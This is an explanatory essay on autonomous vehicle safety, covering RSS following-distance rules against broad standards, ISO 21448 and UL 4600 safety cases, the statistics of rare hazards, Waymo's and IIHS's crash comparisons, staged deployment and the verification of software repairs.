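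A system's safety record in one city may not carry over to another. In *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), the London Assembly Transport Committee was unconvinced that safety results from American cities would hold on London's complex roads. It had also heard of hesitant cars and unexpected manoeuvres. Unfamiliar customs could cause both, but so could narrow streets or poor planning software. The United Nations guidance may leave room for local differences. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), Britain proposed that manufacturers explain how they apply the "competent and careful" standard, taking national conditions into account.

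### Precise rules or broad standards

A precise rule lets people check software before it drives. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes how researchers modelled the RSS rule for following another car in a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and proved that a car obeying the rule will not hit the one in front. They then turned the model into code by steps that preserve the proof, and ran the code in simulation with monitors that measured how well it agreed with the model. Inspectors can also use a precise rule after an incident. If a car followed at 31 metres where the rule required 43, they can establish that it broke the rule without having to judge whether 31 metres was careless.

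A rule like this can also protect a car that wrongly predicts another vehicle's motion, as Waymo's cars did before they hit the towed pickup in Phoenix. The RSS formula uses the current positions and speeds of both vehicles and assumes hard braking. A car that applied it to the part of the pickup in its lane would probably have slowed down, regardless of the path it had predicted for the pickup.

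However, the proof applies only to the world as modeled. It assumes that the sensors are right and that the brakes work as specified, and a formula for following distance does not cover a flooded road, a patrol car weaving across a freeway or an officer hidden behind a bus. Engineers can write more rules for these cases, but Hart's argument about open texture applies to each new rule too. A company can also substitute compliance for care if it treats whatever the rules do not mention as permitted.

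Broad standards handle unforeseen situations better than precise rules do. A regulator can ask whether a careful and competent driver would have entered the flood, even though no rule covers water depth. The draft principle on emergency services covers the hidden officer even if its drafters never considered that case.

A car cannot follow the instruction "be careful" until an engineer has turned it into numbers. A broad standard therefore leaves each company to write its own precise rules, usually in private, and the public may learn what they were only after a crash. Companies also have a reason to choose optimistic assumptions that allow shorter gaps between cars, because shorter gaps make journeys quicker and leave less room for other drivers to cut in. Defenders of standards can reply that a company that chooses badly will lose its authorisation. That gives companies a good reason to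 be cautious, but several incidents may happen before anyone notices a bad choice.

A rule and a standard can also lead to different judgments of the same car. Suppose a self-driving car responds in 0.1 seconds and can reliably brake at 6 m/s². With the other values unchanged, the RSS formula allows it to follow at 11 metres at 45 mph, little more than half a second behind. The proof still holds, but a careful human driver would not follow so closely, and the driver in front might well brake or change lanes in alarm. The British principle on behaving predictably gives a regulator grounds to object to the gap.

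A public formula for following distance seems well justified, because the situation arises constantly, the important quantities are measurable, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues themselves wanted regulators to set the values. Floods and hand signals vary too much for a formula, so regulators will have to rely mostly on a broad standard for them. The British proposal that manufacturers explain how they apply the standard would be much more useful if the explanations included the numbers they use. A regulator could then ask why one company assumes braking at 6 m/s² when another assumes only 4.

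## Deciding when a system is safe enough to deploy

Whether a company works from precise rules or a broad standard, it has to decide when its car is ready to drive with nobody at the wheel. Because no test can cover every situation the car will meet, engineers limit the conditions in which it drives, look for hazards within those limits, argue from the evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable, and keep checking after release.

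### Where and when the car may drive

A system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which it is designed to operate. A robotaxi's ODD might cover mapped city streets with speed limits up to 45 mph, by day or night, in rain but not in snow. The car should refuse to start a trip outside those conditions. If snow begins during a trip, it should find a safe place and stop.

A narrow ODD makes testing more manageable. Six types of road, four kinds of weather, three levels of light and five densities of traffic make 360 combinations. Leaving out freeways and snow reduces them to 225.

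An operational design domain (ODD) lists the conditions a system is designed for, but not everything that can happen in them. A sofa can be lying in the road on any mapped street in fine weather. Some limits, such as "heavy rain", are vague, and the car has to detect when it has crossed one. Training can also miss conditions inside the ODD. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* describes software trained on dry roads and wet roads but not on roads that are still damp after rain. The software might treat a damp road as completely dry.

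As with a classifier's test results, a good safety record on city streets says little about freeways.

### Hazards when nothing is broken

A car can be dangerous even when every part works as designed. Uber's software in Tempe discarded Elaine Herzberg's tracking history because its engineers had written it to do so. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers faults in a vehicle's electronics and software, on the assumption that the car would be safe without them. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), known as ISO 21448, covers hazards that exist without such faults. Its examples include a system that can't perceive its surroundings correctly and one that makes decisions people don't expect.

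ISO 21448 sorts scenarios into four areas. The examples here come from Waymo's history, apart from the last.

| Area | Scenarios | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known and not hazardous | An ordinary red light at a mapped junction |
| 2 | Known and hazardous | Deep water on a 40 mph road, after a car drove into it in April 2026 |
| 3 | Unknown and hazardous | A pickup towed backwards at an angle, before December 2023 |
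| 4 | Unknown and not hazardous | A strange scene that nobody has imagined but the car would handle safely |

Engineers study the design to find hazardous scenarios in area 2 (known and hazardous), then change the software or restrict where the car drives. If the change works, the scenario moves to area 1 (known and safe). Road tests and simulations with randomly varied conditions help find scenarios in area 3 (unknown and hazardous). Finding one moves it only to area 2, because the car is no safer until engineers fix the problem.

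*Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) points out that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk. A company could remove a thousand minor hazards and leave one deadly one. To estimate risk, it also needs to know how often each scenario occurs and how much harm it could do.

The probability that two conditions coincide is easy to get wrong. Suppose low sun dazzles a car's cameras during 2% of its driving, and children cross in front of it during 1%. If the two were independent, they would coincide during 0.02% of its driving. But in winter many children walk to school around sunrise. If 20% of the crossings happen in low sun, the two coincide during 0.2% of its driving, ten times the first estimate. ISO 21448 requires companies to take such dependence into account.

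Engineers cannot list the hazardous scenarios they have not found, but they can count how often testing reveals a new one. If the last million miles revealed five, the next million will probably reveal several more. The SOTIF standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but no way to measure how many hazardous scenarios exist or how probable they are, according to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023). *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) found that readers can interpret the standard's term "hazardous event" in two ways, and that this affects the meaning of other terms the standard uses to evaluate risk.

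Which of the four areas a scenario falls into also depends on the software version. Waymo's August 2025 release made some cars drive past school buses they would previously have waited for, which in effect moved a scenario from area 1 to area 3. ISO 21448 requires developers to plan, before release, how they will monitor the system in use. They may have to reconsider the risk if they find a new hazard or traffic rules change.

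### Making the case for safety

Even with thousands of test results, a company still has to explain why they show that its car is safe enough. It does this in a safety case, which UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) defines as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment.

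Suppose a company claims that its cars will not drive into closed freeway lanes. It supports this with two narrower claims: its staff mark closures on the map, and the cars' cameras detect cones and signs. In trials, staff missed 10% of closures and the cameras missed 5%. If the misses were independent, both safeguards would fail at 0.5% of closures. But a crew that closes a lane in a hurry after an accident may neither announce the closure nor space the cones evenly. If every closure that the cameras missed was also missing from the map, both safeguards would fail at 5% of closures. A reviewer who reads the whole argument can spot the assumption of independence, which would be hard to notice in a list of test results.

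UL 4600 is a standard for safety cases. Its first edition, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), required a safety case that covered essentially everything relevant to safety, and it provided long lists of things to consider. The third edition added self-driving trucks in March 2023. Koopman, who helped to develop the standard, told UL that safety cases offer flexibility "without overly constraining the use of this quickly evolving technology". *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) describes ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 as insufficient for highly automated cars and uses UL 4600 to help fill the gap.

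Following UL 4600, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, does not prove that a car is safe. The standard describes its requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient", and engineers are expected to add to its lists. The company writes its own safety case, usually when it is eager to launch, so people with no stake in the launch should review it critically.

Koopman and Widen (2024) argue in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that the terminology of industry standards overemphasizes specifically identified hazards and assumes a human is supervising the vehicle. Unidentified hazards matter most if there are a great many of them.

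### Ten common hazards or ten thousand rare ones

Suppose one car has ten hazards, each of which causes an incident once per million miles. Another has 10,000 hazards, each of which causes an incident once per billion miles. Both cars average one incident per 100,000 miles. If engineers fix ten hazards in each, the first car has none left, but the second still has 9,990, and its risk has fallen by only 0.1%.

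More testing doesn't help the car with rare hazards much, even if engineers perfectly fix everything they find.

| After 10 million test miles | Ten common hazards | 10,000 rare hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents during testing | About 100 | About 100 |
| Different hazards found | 10 | About 100 |
| Risk removed by fixing them all | 100% | 1% |

Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, gives the example of a car that averages a million miles between dangerous surprises. If there are 100,000 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 billion miles, a billion miles of testing reveals 1% of them. Fixing those raises the average distance between surprises to just 1.01 million miles. Such a long tail of rare surprises could defeat what *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) calls a "drive/fail/fix" approach to development.

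How often incidents repeat can give engineers some idea of which kind of car they have. Each common hazard would cause about ten of the 100 incidents in the table, whereas the rare hazards would probably produce at most one repeat. By this test, Waymo's trouble with school buses and closed lanes looks like a few common hazards, which should be good news for the engineers. But the result depends on how they group the incidents. Driving past a ramp-closure sign and driving between cones could count as one hazard or two, and each could have dozens of triggers.

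The arithmetic assumes that each repair fixes one hazard. If engineers taught a car to keep away from anything that moved unpredictably, they might fix the towed pickup and a hundred other problems at once. Ten repairs of that kind would remove 10% of the rare hazards. But a repair may not work at all. Koopman cites the attempt to train Waymo's cars on the Austin district's school buses, and speculates that behaviour learned by a single end-to-end network may be especially hard to correct. He thinks it could easily take a decade to handle enough rare situations without help from people, if it is possible at all. The arithmetic doesn't establish that forecast, because nobody knows how many rare hazards there really are.

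Another approach is to limit what the car can do when its main software is wrong. In 2018 Koopman recommended pairing complex driving software with a much simpler program that checks whether each action stays within safe limits. The checker could enforce the RSS formula for following distance, for example, but it would still rely on perception, which Koopman considered the hardest part to verify.

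### What miles without a death can prove

Driving a long way and counting the crashes is a poor way to measure the risk of death, because fatal crashes are so rare. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to go to show that they were at least as safe as American drivers, who were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013.

If deaths happen at an average rate of r per mile, the chance of none in N miles is about e^(−rN). A rate that gives less than a 5% chance of such a clean record is hard to believe after the cars have achieved one. The chance is exactly 5% when rN is about 3, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is

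r = 3/N

Setting r to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles gives N = 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance, and a single death during that time would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

Estimating the rate to within 20% is harder still. The cars would have to be involved in about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the rate for human drivers. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion, objected that a fleet could be much larger than 100 cars. A fleet of 100,000 cars, each driving for an hour on 250 days a year, would cover the distance in 14 years. That is true, but a company can hardly deploy 100,000 driverless cars before it knows whether they are safe enough.

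Injuries are common enough to measure. In 2013 there were 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a self-driving car was no worse than human drivers.

These calculations assume that the risk stays the same. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, warns that every software update and every change in the surroundings may invalidate earlier experience. Suppose a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and gets new software every four weeks, so each version covers 16 million miles. Even with no deaths, the upper bound on that version's death rate is about 19 per 100 million miles, or 17 times the human rate. Ignoring all the earlier miles would be too strict, since most of the software usually stays the same, but the August 2025 release shows that one change can introduce a new danger.

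### Waymo's crash record

Waymo publishes the largest comparison between driverless cars and human drivers. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The crash counts in the table were calculated from its published percentages and differences.

| Crashes involving | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers | Reduction |
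|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| An airbag in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |

Waymo takes its crash data from the reports that all operators of driverless cars must file with NHTSA, and counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. The human benchmark comes from police reports and mileage data for passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo weights the benchmark toward the districts where its cars drive most, since crash rates vary within a city.

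People don't report every crash to the police, so Waymo assumes that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes are missing and raises the benchmark to allow for them. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. The other two benchmarks have no such correction, which probably makes the human drivers look safer than they were.

The figures for severe crashes are less certain because they are based on only three crashes. That count is consistent with a true average of about 0.6 to 8.8 crashes over this distance. Compared with the 58 crashes expected, this is a reduction of 85% to 99%, if the benchmark is accurate. Waymo also leaves a crash out of this category if it cannot get the police report in time, and two missing crashes would lower the estimated reduction from 95% to 91%.

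Results for single cities can be much weaker evidence. Waymo reports 100% fewer severe crashes in Atlanta, where human drivers would have had about two over the same distance. A fleet as safe as those drivers would have a 15% chance of having no severe crashes.

Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison. Its total mileage is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but their calculation applies only if there are no deaths, and it uses a national death rate that includes freeways and country roads.

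The results have changed little as the fleet has grown. Waymo reported 92% fewer severe crashes at about 170 million miles and 94% fewer in its next update, published in June, at 220 million (Waymo, 2026). The reduction in injury crashes stayed at 82%. This stability offers only limited reassurance, because each total includes all the earlier miles. If a faulty software update doubled the injury rate for the last 10 million miles, the overall reduction would fall only from 82.1% to about 81.5%.

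### An independent study and the choice of driver

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American insurers, published its own comparison in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS researchers read the crash reports and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, which left 64 for Waymo's driverless cars. That is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

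Waymo's overall crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers, and its injury crash rate was 81% lower, almost the same as in Waymo's own analysis. The independent result makes it less likely that Waymo got its figures by choosing a favourable method, although both analyses rely on crash reports and mileage that Waymo supplied. The reduction for all crashes was 76% in Phoenix but 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, but the sample was small.

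Both studies compare Waymo with human drivers in general. This is the right comparison for estimating how a robotaxi service changes the number of crashes, if it replaces typical drivers. It doesn't show whether the cars meet the British standard of a careful and competent driver. If such drivers had half the average rate of injury crashes, Waymo's reduction compared with them would be 64% instead of 82%.

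The comparison also depends on location. Koopman (2023) noted that South Carolina had 3.4 times as many road deaths per mile as Massachusetts in 2019, so a company could make its cars look safer by comparing them with drivers in a more dangerous place. Waymo reduces this problem by using local data, though it cannot adjust for the time of day. Its vehicles are also newer, which might explain some of the difference between its cars and human drivers. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, which Waymo worked on with the insurer Swiss Re, its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than people driving recent models, so newer vehicles seem to explain very little of the gap.

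The comparison also excludes freeways, one of the places where Waymo's cars have had the most trouble. They entered closed freeway lanes 24 times in 2026. According to Quartz (2026), analysts have noted that the cars are restricted to mapped urban roads. Even on city streets, illegally passing a school bus does not affect the crash count unless the car hits something.

### Fewer injuries and repeated failures

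Waymo's record is a strong argument for keeping its cars on the road while engineers fix unusual failures. Its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than the benchmark predicts. If the company stopped all its cars for four weeks and average human drivers covered the 16 million miles instead, there would be about 50 more injury crashes. The increase could be smaller, since some passengers would take a bus, ride with a careful taxi driver, or stay home. Waymo also cites a RAND study which found that waiting for nearly perfect cars could cause more harm than introducing cars only slightly safer than human drivers.

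In *Beyond Net Risk for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman (2024) argues that low average risk is not enough, and that companies should also have to avoid negligent driving and unfair shifts of risk from one group to another. Suppose a fleet prevented 800 injuries to drivers and passengers but caused 20 additional injuries to children at bus stops. Total injuries would fall by 780, but the children would be worse off. Waymo's data show 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, but the figure doesn't separate out children near school buses, so it can't rule out a greater risk to a small group like this.

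Society holds human drivers responsible for individual dangerous acts, even when their overall record is good. Someone who has driven for 30 years without a crash still gets a ticket for passing a stopped school bus, even if nobody was hurt, because the same behaviour would eventually cause an injury. Koopman applies this reasoning to near misses by robotaxis, arguing that a fleet can't keep relying on luck as it grows.

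Repeated failures are also evidence of how well the company fixes faults. If a car enters a closed lane, that shows its software has a fault. If it happens again after a repair, that suggests the company misunderstood the cause, tested the repair badly or underestimated how much closures vary. Any of these would be a reason to doubt the next repair, even if the injury rate is very low.

The crash record is a good reason not to withdraw the whole fleet over repeated failures confined to one setting, but it is weak evidence for letting the cars continue in that setting, because it either excludes the setting or mixes it with millions of ordinary miles. A company can stop freeway rides, or avoid streets near schools at certain hours, and keep most of the safety benefit elsewhere. This is harder if the failures have no common setting to avoid.

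### Expanding in stages

Starting with a small fleet limits how much harm a hidden fault can do before somebody finds it. Suppose a fault causes an incident once per 100,000 miles, each car drives 150 miles a day, and engineers need ten days to diagnose and stop it. A pilot fleet of 50 cars would average less than one incident in that time, while a fleet of 4,000 would average 60.

Waymo has expanded roughly in this way, opening to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, before starting limited operations in Austin in 2024. A company can also release new software to a few cars first. These steps delay wider deployment, and in the meantime people who might have used a safer service continue to drive themselves. A small fleet also still misses rare faults. In 90 days, the 50 cars would cover 675,000 miles, enough for about an even chance of meeting a hazard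 that occurs once per million miles, but less than a one in 1,000 chance of meeting one that occurs once per billion.

A company or regulator should decide in advance what results would allow the next stage of deployment. Otherwise they may be tempted to treat each incident as an exception and expand on schedule. The results should also come from conditions like those of the next stage, because a year without trouble on quiet suburban streets is weak evidence that a car will be safe in a crowded city centre.

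### Reporting incidents and restricting cars

Regulators need incident reports to tell whether an expansion is going well. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, but not how far the cars drove. Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, but IIHS found that other companies do not, so nobody outside those companies can calculate their crash rates. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said the reporting system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

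A better system would count miles and dangerous events that didn't end in a crash, such as passing a school bus or driving into a closed lane. It would also count how often cars met those situations. Companies would have to spend staff time on this and give up some commercial secrecy. More reporting can also make the serious cases harder to find. When IIHS examined the reports, it had to remove hundreds of duplicates and then about a quarter of the remaining reports, including some in which no real crash had taken place. A company that looks harder for its own mistakes may also appear more dangerous than one that doesn't, so regulators should be careful about comparing raw totals.

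When reports reveal a problem, narrowing the ODD is usually the fastest response, as with the freeway restrictions of 2026. The company loses fares, and passengers have slower trips or go back to human drivers. A restriction can also shift risk to other roads, because a robotaxi that avoids a freeway has to drive through more junctions and past more pedestrians.

### Checking that a repair worked

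Engineers usually begin by replaying the original incident with the new software. This can show that the car would now behave correctly in that scene, but it is weak evidence about other scenes with the same cause. A better test uses many variations of the incident, including some that the engineers who wrote the fix have never seen.

The new software then needs a trial on the road, and the formula for deaths works much better here because violations are more common than deaths. Suppose cars passed one in 200 stopped school buses before a repair. If the repair did nothing, the cars would have only a 5% chance of meeting 600 stopped buses in a row without a violation. A fleet that met 100 a day would probably expose a useless repair within six school days.

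Proving that a repair works well takes longer. To show with 95% confidence that the violation rate had fallen to one in 2,000 encounters, the cars would need about 6,000 encounters without a violation, which would take 12 weeks of school. One violation would raise the number to about 9,500. The company would also have to count every encounter, including those without a violation, and let an independent party check the count. The public has never had those figures for Waymo's disputed school bus repair.

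Such a trial exposes children to the remaining danger, so the company should put a trained person at the wheel until the evidence is good enough. If the whole fleet takes part, that means paying hundreds or thousands of drivers. Using only a tenth of the fleet would lengthen the trial from 12 weeks to 120, which is more than three school years. The drivers also have to stay alert through thousands of uneventful stops, and Uber's operator in Tempe failed to stay alert on a familiar route.
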